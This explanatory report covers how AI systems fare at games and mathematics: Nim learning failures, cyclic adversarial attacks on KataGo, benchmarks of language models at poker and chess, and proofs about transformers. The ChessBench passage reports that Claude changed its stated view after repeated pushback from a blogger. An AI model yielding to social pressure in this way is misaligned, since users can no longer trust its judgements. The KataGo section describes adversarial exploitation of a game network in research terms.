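The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes a game to the model and manages what it remembers. That harness used features designed by OpenAI, so 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with the March result. But since the model was the same, most of its shortfall at 62.7% came from the original harness.

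Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, which runs it, had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set. The corrections can't explain the whole rise, because the 2025 score would have been only about 47% even if an extra 42% of the early answers had been right but marked wrong.

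It is harder to say what changed here than in the games, because AI companies alter model size, training and computing all at once and publish few experiments that separate the effects. The gaps closed quickly, but we can't tell from the scores whether closing them took only greater scale or a change in method.

### Claims that held for longer

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday understanding depends on skills and a sense of context that nobody can fully write down as facts and rules. Most AI researchers at the time were trying to do just that. His criticism of their method held up for more than 40 years, and programs with handwritten knowledge were still failing at the Winograd competition in 2016.

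Language models got past the obstacle by learning from text, without anyone having to state the rules. So Dreyfus had identified a limit of programming with explicit rules, and his argument fails if we apply it to every possible computer. No pronoun test could show whether language models have common sense in the fuller way he meant it, which involves having a body and caring about what happens.

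Driving followed a similar course at first. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is hard to reduce to rules. That year, no vehicle finished a desert race for driverless cars run by DARPA, an American military research agency. Five vehicles finished the next year's race. By 2010, Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over.

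Driverless cars took much longer to spread than the industry had promised. Several companies had predicted that they would be widespread by about 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and then expanded one city at a time.

Part of the difficulty is that driving, as Kocijan and colleagues mention, requires near-perfect performance, whereas a Go program can lose a thousand practice games without hurting anyone. Proving that cars are this reliable takes a great deal of driving. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. A fleet exactly that safe would have about a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, so an operator would need to drive about that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than average.

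Levy and Murnane's claim about the left turn proved wrong within a few years, but people who doubted that driverless cars would soon be everywhere were right for much longer.

### Why a list of fallen tasks is misleading

These cases don't show that most claims of this kind fail, because people are more likely to remember the ones that did. Suppose people had declared 100 tasks beyond machines, and machines later did 40 of them. A writer who remembers 30 of those 40 tasks but only six of the other 60 will have a list on which machines did 83% of the tasks, more than twice the true share. The bias is likely to be strong, because newspapers report a machine's victory over a champion but not another year without one.

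People also build tests from tasks that can be solved and scored. FrontierMath uses only problems whose answers a computer can check, and ARC-AGI uses only puzzles that people can solve. Tasks that take years, or where experts disagree about what counts as success, rarely become tests. Designers also look for problems that current models fail, so scores on a new test almost always start low. A rapid rise from 3% is impressive, but we can't infer from it how quickly machines will improve at work that is hard to score.

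Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Someone who looked only at forecasts like his would conclude that AI always takes longer than predicted.

A biased list can still show that a particular argument was wrong. If someone claims that a program needs human intuition to play Go well, one program that plays well without it refutes the claim, however the example was chosen. We can therefore learn more from the reasons people gave for thinking a task was beyond machines than from the number of such tasks that machines later did.

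### Which reasons failed most often

| Reason for thinking machines would fail | Tasks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too many possibilities to search | Go, Arimaa, poker, Stratego | Programs learned or calculated which possibilities to ignore |
| Needs human judgement or understanding | Go, Winograd schemas | Networks learned from examples or self-play |
| Too much hidden information | Poker, Stratego | New methods dealt with it, at falling cost |
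| Nobody can write down the rules | Common sense, driving | Often true, but programs learned without written rules |
| Mistakes are rare but very costly | Driving | Progress was slow and went place by place |

In all four games, the size of the search proved to be a poor reason for thinking the task was beyond machines. The 30,000 years given for Go was the time one method would take, not a fixed property of the game. The argument that a game required human judgement failed because people assumed a machine would have to reach the answer the way they did, and often it didn't.

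The argument that a task requires reliability held up best, because rare cases need checking whatever method a program uses. The argument is weak in bridge, where a side can lose at most 24 IMPs on one deal.

Few people work on bridge, as was true of Arimaa, and the known methods handle its hidden information badly, as was true of Stratego. Programs could therefore master bridge suddenly and cheaply. But Arimaa and Stratego don't require a program to explain its private signals to its opponents or to understand theirs, so their histories offer little guidance about how hard that part of bridge will be.

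## Why can the method that mastered Go fail at Nim, and its programs lose to simple traps?

Nim is a children's game that anyone can learn to play perfectly in a few minutes. Programs that learn it by self-play, as the best Go programs learned Go, play it badly once there are more than a few heaps of counters. The Go programs play far above human level in ordinary games but fall for a trap that a person can learn to set. Nim and Go are both closed games of perfect information, so hidden cards and unfamiliar partners can't explain either failure.

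### A game with a complete solution

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete theory of the game in 1901.

To find the right move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them without carrying. A column's total is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The result is called the nim-sum, and the winning strategy is to make it zero on every turn. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the calculation looks like this:

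| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the twos column is odd, so the player has to change that digit in one heap and leave the other digits alone. Changing it in the heap of three turns 011 into 001, which means taking two counters. Changing it in the heap of four or five would make the heap larger, which the rules don't allow. Taking two from the heap of three is therefore the only winning move.

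The opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5, where every column is even. Any move changes one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make all the columns even again by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and changing that heap's digit in every odd column. Each turn removes counters, and the first player eventually takes the last one.

The solution to Nim also applies to many other games. In an impartial game, both players always have the same legal moves, unlike in chess, where each player can move only their own pieces. Mathematicians have proved that if the last player to move wins, every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

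### How AlphaZero-style learning works

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its method repeats four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and estimates who will win.
2. A search tries out sequences of moves, starting with those the network favours, and arrives at a better choice than the network alone.
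3. The program plays games against itself using the search.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's choices and the results of the games.

At each turn of the search, the program follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 to 1, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is how many times the search has passed through the position, n is how many times it has tried this move, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 10,000. An untried move with a probability of 2% gets a bonus of 2, enough to outweigh any difference in Q, so the search will try it. If the probability is 0.01%, the bonus is only 0.01, and the search will probably not try the move.

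The loop improves the program as long as the network is somewhat better than random guessing. The network's guesses then direct the search to good moves, and the network trains on those moves. If the guesses are bad, the search is wasted and the network learns little from the results.

### What the programs learned about Nim

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) tested this method on boards with five, six and seven heaps. A revised version of the paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). The programs used an LSTM, a kind of network that reads its input one item at a time and can in principle compute a nim-sum. During training, they searched 50 sequences a move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven.

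The table shows how the trained networks evaluated the opening position, which began every practice game. The heap sizes determine the numbers of positions.

| Opening heaps | Possible positions | Probability given to a winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 97.9% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 92.8% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | About the same as any other move |

On the seven-heap board, the network had learned almost nothing useful about the opening and rated the position after every possible first move as roughly even. More than four million simulations did not correct this. Two of the three winning moves received 1.15% and 0.65% of the search, while an equal split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%. (The paper lists the third as taking seven counters from the heap of nine, but the nim-sum rule gives three.) A simple program that worked backwards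 from the empty board could solve all 645,120 positions with far less computation.

Even on the smallest board, the network went badly wrong after the opening. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. The network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. It correctly evaluated that move as losing, but the search still tried the winning move in only about nine of roughly 4.2 million simulations (0.00021%).

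More search did help in a six-heap position where the network favoured a wrong move less strongly, giving it a probability of 47.4%. The search settled on the winning move after 65,536 simulations, about a thousand times as many as in training.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can memorise a few good openings and steer the game towards familiar positions. The Nim programs kept improving by the usual measure, their ratings against earlier versions of themselves, but their accuracy across all positions was lower on larger boards.

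### Is the network to blame?

Two control experiments on the five-heap board suggest that the network causes much of the trouble. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table, which stored a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. After training, the table chose the right move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. So the practice games contained enough information to play fairly well, but the network failed to extract it. A table can only memorise, though, so it would be no use on a board with too many positions to visit.

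The table was not much better than the network at estimating who would win. That comparison is hard to interpret because the player to move wins in exactly 90% of the 3,840 positions, so a program that always predicted a win would score well.

The second experiment kept the network but changed the game. One player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. The network learned to play this version correctly within ten rounds of training. This makes it less likely that a fault in the program or its representation of the board caused the failure at ordinary Nim. It is weaker evidence that the nim-sum is the problem, because the best strategy in the altered game is always to take a single counter, which would be easy to learn anyway.

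The experiments also don't rule out that other settings would work. Zhou and Riis found that larger networks made training less stable, but they acknowledge they could not test every combination, and they left several newer versions of the algorithm for later work. Their results can't be used to plot a curve showing where more computing stops helping.

### Why similar positions mislead

A learning program has to judge positions it has never seen by their similarity to ones it has. This works well in Go, because moving one stone in a quiet corner rarely changes who is winning. In Nim, similarity can mislead the program. The position with heaps of 1, 4 and 5 counters is lost for the player to move, but all six positions that differ from it by one counter are wins, so a program that judged it by those neighbours would wrongly call it a win.

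An example from Zhou and Riis shows how little partial information helps in Nim. A position has one heap of two counters and 100 other places, each of which holds one counter or none. If the number of single counters is even, the only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two. If it is odd, the only winning move is to take one of them. If one of the 100 places is covered, a player who sees the other 99 has to guess, just as if all 100 were covered. In Go, a good player could still tell a lot about who was ahead with a corner of the board covered.

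This is the parity problem, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. A network that uses 90 of the 100 places correctly does no better than one that uses none, so training can't improve it gradually. Some kinds of network provably cannot compute parity at all. An LSTM can, but it has difficulty learning the rule.

The training data make a large difference. Zhou and Riis describe an experiment, proposed by OpenAI, in which an LSTM had to learn parity from 100,000 strings of zeros and ones. It failed when every string had 50 digits but succeeded when the lengths varied from one to 50, apparently because it learned the rule from the short strings and extended it to the long ones.

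Self-play makes it harder to solve Nim by starting with small boards. Early in training the program plays badly, so the winner of a practice game often started from a position that should have lost, and the network learns from the wrong label. In most games these errors average out, but in parity a few can obscure the rule. Zhou and Riis would have expected parity alone to cause trouble only beyond about 50 heaps, but in self-play the trouble began below ten.

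### Ways to make Nim learnable

Zhou and Riis suggest combining the network with a separate module for logical operations, or letting the program take actions that are not moves in the game. A person working out a nim-sum might scribble on paper, and a program could likewise learn when to call a calculator. Zhou and Riis built neither system. A few lines of ordinary code would play Nim perfectly, so the hard part would be getting the program to discover that it needs that code.

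Riis's *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) instead changes the information that the network receives. If the network receives the previous board as well as the current one, and the previous nim-sum was zero, it can work out which binary digits to change from the one heap that changed, however many other heaps there are. Suppose the heaps were 1, 4 and 5 and the opponent reduced the five to two. In binary, 101 became 010, so all three digits changed. The reply is to change the same three digits in another heap. Four (100) becomes three (011), which leaves 1, 3 and 2, with a nim-sum of zero.

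Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with a million examples of correct replies. A network that saw one board rarely found the right reply, while a similar network that saw two boards learned to find it. The second board reduced a calculation over the whole board to one about a single heap, even though one board already contains everything a player needs. However, the trick works only once the nim-sum has been zero, so it can't find the first winning move from an arbitrary position.

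Riis's second remedy can find the nim-sum by having the program simulate the rest of the game several times, with both sides following a fixed rule each time. If they always take one counter, the first player wins exactly when the total number of counters is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so the last digit is 0. Next, both sides take two counters from a heap whenever they can and one otherwise. The heaps then take two, two and three moves to clear, for a total of seven. Because the last digit was 0 and seven is odd, the twos digit is 1. A similar rule based on fours gives the remaining digit. In Riis's tests, networks trained to imitate such rules correctly classified every position as won or lost.

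A third design reads the heaps one at a time and keeps a running nim-sum, much as a person would. Riis proves that it works but reports no training experiments with it. In 2017, the AI researcher John Schulman suggested feeding heaps to a network this way, after Friedman challenged programmers to build a system that would discover perfect Nim play for itself.

None of Riis's remedies meets that challenge, because the networks learned from correct replies or from rules he had designed with the solution in mind. His experiments show that a modest change to the input lets a network learn the strategy with a teacher, but it is still unknown whether a network could learn it through self-play.

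### A trap for Go programs

Chess programs of the same type have blind spots too, though search usually corrects for them. Zhou and Riis gave LCZero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Its network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, but the search found the right move after examining a few positions. In a position from a real game, LCZero missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess program would find the mate almost at once.

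Such oversights matter more if an opponent can cause them on purpose. Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strong Go program that Shin Jin-seo faced in 2026. They call such a program an adversarial policy. It looks for its victim's mistakes and doesn't need to be good at Go in general.

Its most successful trap is what researchers call a cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The attacker then gradually closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all of it.

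The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry it out himself. Without a computer's help, he won convincingly against several Go programs that were stronger than any human, so the programs share the weakness.

### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's practice so that it would learn the correct replies. For *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers took an existing attacking program and trained it further against the improved KataGo.

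| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Retrained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Between these tests, in February 2024, the developer had added positions from the first retrained attacker and from another kind of attack. The next attacker built a larger, longer ring. The shapes inside the ring also varied between attacks, though they barely affected the best play and a person would have handled any of them easily. KataGo had learned to handle particular examples of the trap, but not the general principle that a ring of stones needs empty points like any other group.

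The new attackers still won less often than the original had against a version of KataGo without adversarial training, which suggests that this defence made attacks harder to find and perhaps left fewer of them. The paper tested three defences, including switching to a different type of neural network, and newly trained attackers beat each one. These results are from 2024, so later versions of KataGo may hold up better.

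### Would the same repair work for both?

The Nim program never learned a rule that applies to every position. It plays badly almost everywhere on the larger boards, so an ordinary test would quickly expose the problem. KataGo learned Go extremely well, except for a kind of position that hardly ever came up in its practice games. It could win thousands of games against professionals without anyone noticing this weakness, because professionals have no reason to build such a strange position.

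More search does not reliably fix these failures in either game. It worked for the Nim program in one six-heap position but failed in others, on both smaller and larger boards. In Go, searching ten million positions per move was not enough. In both games the network guides the search, so a confident mistake by the network can keep the search from finding the answer. Exhaustive search would avoid this on a small Nim board, but Go has far too many positions.

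Changing the representation helped much more in Nim. Once the input included the previous board, the network had a simple pattern to learn. The equivalent in Go might be an input that directly encodes which stones are connected and how many empty points they have left. Switching to another type of network did not have the same effect, perhaps because the new network still had to learn these facts from examples.

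The effect of scale is less clear. Larger networks did not help with Nim, but Zhou and Riis tried only networks that are small by current standards. KataGo had far more training and still lost to the trap. The 2024 paper concludes only that adversarial training had failed "at its current scale", so a much larger effort might succeed. Each round of that training did make the program harder to attack.

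Nim is the better candidate for a limit of method, because changing the input removed a difficulty that extra search had not. There is no such evidence for Go, where none of the tested defences solved the problem. Neither case is a limit in principle, since people can calculate nim-sums and count the empty points around a ring.

A bridge program trained by self-play could have similar blind spots, but opponents would find them harder to exploit. A Go player can steer every game towards the same trap, whereas bridge players have to wait for suitable cards. A 10-IMP mistake that comes up on one deal in 100 loses an average of 0.1 IMPs a deal. If opponents could provoke it with a particular bid on one deal in ten, it would lose an average of 1 IMP a deal, twice the advantage the world's strongest players have over other experts. Opponents would have the most freedom to try this during the auction.

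## How well do general language models play games, and how fast is that changing?

General language models still play poker and chess far worse than the best programs built for those games, although their poker has improved greatly since 2023. They do much better at a card game after training on records of it. They can also write game-playing programs, but the bridge programs that one model wrote in 2026 lost heavily to WBridge5.

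### From text to a move

A chess program stores the board as data, and its code generates only legal moves. A language model receives the position as text, such as a list of the moves so far. It writes its reasoning a word or part of a word at a time, then names a move. Nothing in this process updates a board according to the rules. If the model misstates where a bishop is, the rest of its reasoning may build on the mistake.

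Even rare mistakes matter over a whole game. A model that makes an illegal move once in 450 turns will finish a 40-turn game without one about 91.5% of the time (0.9978⁴⁰). At one illegal move in 100 turns, that falls to 67%.

Software around the model can help by restating the position before each turn, listing the legal moves, or rejecting an illegal move and asking for another, so two tests of the same model can give very different results.

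Testing language models against the same strong opponent shows more clearly how good they are, and how quickly they are improving, than having them play each other. In *ChessArena*, by Liu, He and colleagues, 13 language models played more than 800 games of chess against each other. A tournament like this can rank the models, but the winner may still be a poor player.

### Poker against a superhuman program

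The best test of this kind is in poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language model configurations at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that had beaten the 2018 computer poker champion by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The researchers work for the company that owns GTO Wizard AI. The models received each hand's history as text and could not use calculators or other tools.

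A lucky run of cards could easily distort the results of 5,000 hands, so the researchers used a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. This cuts the spread of the results to about a third, which has roughly the same effect as playing ten times as many hands.

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, longest reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
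| GPT-5.4, longest reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, shorter reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| A player who always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| A player who acts at random | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

The ± figures are one standard deviation, so the top four results are too close to rank. But the models have clearly improved. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who always folds. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4.

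For comparison, the four professionals who played Libratus in 2017 lost about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. GTO Wizard AI and Libratus may differ in strength, so GPT-5.3 may still be well below the professionals' level. Provost and colleagues say the models are approaching professional play but are still far below GTO Wizard AI.

The latest gains between releases were much smaller. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini 3 Pro. Letting GPT-5.3 reason for longer raised the cost of the test from $288 to $1,041 and improved the result by only 2.2 big blinds, which is within the noise. Progress may have been levelling off, or the releases may have been too close together to show much change. These results are from March 2026. Models improved so quickly at ARC-AGI-3 over the next six months that newer ones may also play poker much better.

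Every model tested sometimes misread its own cards, a basic mistake given that a player has only two private cards to remember. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of the same suit as different suits or the reverse. The mistake mostly happened when the model received its cards, and it then affected the rest of the hand.

The models were also predictable. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 raised again.

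GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark misses much of what a model could lose by being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every time to one who notices the pattern. An expert with time to study the models might beat them by more than the benchmark suggests, as Phillip Martin did with the bridge program Jack.

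### Chess with and without help

The chess results are less reliable. The benchmark ChessBench measures how often language models make legal moves and how well they play. Its figures here are second-hand, from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary written by the language model Claude and published in the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). According to the post, Claude at first disputed the blogger's view that language models play chess worse than a competent human, but agreed after repeated pushback, so Claude's conclusions need checking against the figures.

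ChessBench multiplies the share of moves that were legal by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest result, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764, so at most 23.6% of its games did.

The strongest player on ChessBench was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an Elo rating of 1149. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. Grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or higher, although ChessBench's ratings may not exactly match human tournament ratings.

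According to the summary, the models play badly because they lose track of the board. Its figures only partly support this. GPT-5.4 was best at avoiding illegal moves but had a rating of 1029, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 120 points higher despite a lower legality score of 0.810.

The summary's main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The summary omits the version of Opus and how the test worked, and 8% is so far below the other results that the conditions must have been very different. Even with the list, Opus made an illegal move more than a quarter of the time, though it only had to copy a listed move, so working out which moves are legal was only part of its difficulty.

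Two other tests suggest that the models also have trouble choosing good moves. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) let models ask for the legal moves and tested the best models against a chess engine of adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, was still rated only 758. Epoch AI (2025) gave models separate chess positions, each with a single best move according to the engine Stockfish. The models didn't have to remember a game, but the best score in December 2025 was below 40%.

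The ratings of 758 and 1149 come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) argue in *ChessQA* that it is hard to tell how chess ability changes with model size or training because earlier chess tests are ad hoc and narrow. The evidence of improvement is much better in poker, where old and new models faced the same opponent.

### Training a language model on card games

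Poor results from a general model don't show how well it could play after training on the game. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, trained three fairly small language models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, on eight games: dou dizhu, Guandan, Riichi mahjong, Uno, gin rummy and three forms of poker. They did not include bridge. The closest game was Guandan, which is also played by two pairs of partners but has no auction.

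The researchers used a million recorded decisions for each of the first three games and 400,000 for each of the others. The mahjong records came from expert human players, and the rest came from other programs. The researchers kept only the winners' decisions. At each turn, the model received the rules, its cards, the earlier actions and a list of legal choices, and learned to copy what the winner had done.

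The table shows the results for the three hardest games after training on a mixture of all eight. The ranges cover the three models, and GPT-4o had no special training.

| Game and measure | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou dizhu, games won | 9–16% | 85–88% | 18% |
| Guandan, rounds won | 0% | 63–70% | 2% |
| Mahjong, average score from 0 to 3 | 0.04–0.08 | 1.08–1.38 | 0.25 |

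In mahjong, the models played against a strong program called Mortal. Four equal players would each average 1.5, and over the 50 games in the test, luck alone could move that average by about 0.3 either way. The best of the three models may therefore have been about as good as Mortal.

In dou dizhu and Guandan, the models played against simpler programs that followed fixed rules, so their win rates in those games are less impressive. Wang and colleagues report that the models approached the level of the specialised programs whose play they had copied. In the other five games, the opponents played at random, so those results are weak evidence of how the models would do against good players.

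These models could play well without being designed for each game. But they learned from good moves that other programs or people had already worked out, and the prompt included the position and the legal choices. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to imitate a strong player, which is easier than discovering good moves itself.

More training data helped, but a larger model didn't always help. In dou dizhu, a model with 14 billion parameters won 86% of its games as the lone "landlord" but only 57% as one of the two "farmers", and did worse overall than a version half its size. Wang and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because when the farmers won, the researchers kept both farmers' decisions, although one of them may have played badly and relied on a good partner. Records of winning bridge pairs would have the same problem.

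Training on one game sometimes helped with another. One model's win rate at dou dizhu rose from 9% to 29% after it trained only on Guandan, which has similar rules, but fell to 2% when it trained only on mahjong instead.

Training on all eight games also made the models significantly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A second round of training, with 60,000 examples from those subjects and 8,000 from the games, recovered part of the loss and left most game results about the same. A company could avoid the loss in its main model by training a separate copy for games, although that copy would be a weaker general model.

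### Programs that a language model writes

A language model can also contribute to a game without playing it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.5 Flash write C++ programs rather than play the games itself.

Each program has two parts. The first is a general search method, which decides which sequences of moves to examine and how to combine the results. The second is knowledge of a particular game: which moves look promising, who is probably winning and, in games with hidden cards, which hands the other players might hold. The system improves both parts in a loop:

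1. It picks an earlier piece of code that did well.
2. Gemini proposes a change to it.
3. The system compiles the new code and, where there are hidden cards, checks that the code doesn't look at them.
4. The new program plays test games, and the system stores its results.
5. Once the programs stop improving against the current opponent, the best of them becomes the next opponent.

A good search method could look bad if the game knowledge was poor, and the reverse. The system therefore tests new game knowledge with a standard search like AlphaZero's. It scores a new search method by how much of the remaining room for improvement it gains over that standard search:

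gain = (new result − standard result) / (best possible result − standard result)

If the standard search averages 0.6 out of 1 in a game and the new one averages 0.7, the gain is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. This puts games with very different scoring on the same scale.

The researchers repeated the whole process five times. On average, the new search methods ranked above the standard search in 65% of the 50 games used in development and 62% of 19 others. But when both used neural networks already trained on a game, the new methods ranked higher in only 53% of games, which is no clear advantage.

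The complete programs were much weaker than specialised ones. In chess, they averaged at most 6.7% against Stockfish on its weakest setting and scored nothing against its medium setting. They did better at Othello, scoring 32–41% against a strong program on its weakest setting, but again scored nothing against its medium setting. The researchers conclude that better search can't make up for missing knowledge of a game.

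Guessing hidden cards caused a further problem. In a small form of poker, the amount a perfect opponent could win from the program rose from 0.91 to 1.21 when the program used Gemini's code for inferring hidden cards from the other player's actions. A player who trusts such inferences is easier to deceive. Bridge programs face the same risk when they infer an opponent's hand from the bidding.

### What happened at bridge

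In bridge, two copies of a program played as partners against two copies of WBridge5. The table gives the results when the program examined 800 sequences before each decision. A win means a better score on the deal, and the margins are in ordinary bridge points.

| Program | Deals won | Average margin, points a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 7.7% | −1,154 |
| Run 2 | 24.0% | −795 |
| Run 3 | 37.0% | −439 |
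| Run 4 | 0.0% | −5,482 |
| Run 5 | 9.6% | −1,781 |
| Average of the five runs | 15.7% | −1,930 |
| Same search methods with a small neural network | 5.6% | −1,273 |

These are very large defeats. Even the best run lost by an average of more than 420 points per deal, the score for a successful contract of four spades in the first section's example. Excluding run 4, whose bidding rule had no upper limit, the average loss would be 1,042 points, which is better than the neural network's result.

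The fault in run 4 is easy to describe and would probably be easy for a person to fix. The loop may have missed it because its practice opponents were mostly earlier versions of the same program, which may not have punished overbidding the way WBridge5 did.

More search did not reduce the gap in bridge. Programs that examined 1,600 sequences instead of 100 still won about 13% of deals on average. In Go on a nine-by-nine board, the same increase raised the programs' score against KataGo's weakest setting from 1.2% to 9.6%. This suggests that the bridge programs lacked good bidding rules more than computing time.

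The matches don't show how well Gemini itself would bid, or how good a bridge program a language model could write if bridge were the only goal. The researchers wanted search methods that worked across many games, and they used one language model throughout. The margins also can't be compared directly with those of the bidding networks that beat WBridge5, because the networks' margins were measured in IMPs, in tests without real card play.

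### What a model with tools could add

A language model with tools could call existing bridge software, such as GIB, instead of writing its own. It would then play the cards about as well as that program, however poor its own judgement was, so its results would be weak evidence of the model's own skill.

The model itself could do more in bidding. Unlike the bidding networks, it could read a plain-language description of its opponents' system, much as language models read a list of conventions in the Hanabi experiments. It might also be able to explain its own bids.

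But the model would have to keep track of 13 cards of its own, and GPT-5.3 sometimes misread a hand of two. It would be safer to have ordinary software store the cards and the auction, and the model handle only the meaning of the bids. The poker, chess and card-game studies described here didn't test this combination at bridge.

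## When does a mathematical proof show that a limit will last?

A proof establishes a lasting limit only for systems that meet its assumptions. Several well-known proofs about language models apply to a network that must answer immediately, and the limit disappears when the network can write out intermediate steps or use other software. Other proofs apply to every possible computer, but those limits apply to people too.

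Four questions help to tell how far a proof reaches:

1. Does it cover one component, such as a neural network, or the whole system that uses the component?
2. What does it hold fixed, such as time, memory, training data or the number of steps?
3. Does it concern the worst case or typical cases?
4. Do people escape the limit?

For example, a calculator with an eight-digit display can't show one third exactly, because the decimal 0.333… never ends. This proof applies to anything, including a person, that writes numbers as decimals with a fixed number of digits. It concerns the worst case, since a quarter is exactly 0.25. A person can avoid the problem by writing "1/3", and so can a calculator that displays fractions. The proof will always be correct, but it gives no reason to expect calculators to stay worse than people at handling thirds.

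### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions through a process called attention. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of calculation to produce each token, whether the text has ten tokens or 10,000.

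*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) examines whether a transformer can tell in one pass if a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. This is the parity problem from Nim.

Hahn first considered "hard" attention, in which each attention unit takes input only from the position with the highest score. He proved that a small share of the bits, fixed at well-chosen values, can attract nearly all the attention. The answer then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, however long the string is. Flipping an unused bit changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network must get some strings wrong.

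Real transformers use "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn showed that, with soft attention, changing one bit in a string of n bits changes the final result by at most a constant divided by n. So as the string gets longer, the network becomes less able to give clearly different answers for odd and even, and its predictions approach chance.

However, Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy. To keep its confidence high on long strings, they used layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers inside the network and can magnify tiny differences. Hahn's proof for soft attention had assumed that nothing in the network would magnify differences in this way.

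Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a broader limit. They assumed only that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which may grow slowly as the input gets longer. Such a transformer can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if each gate can count how many of its inputs are on.

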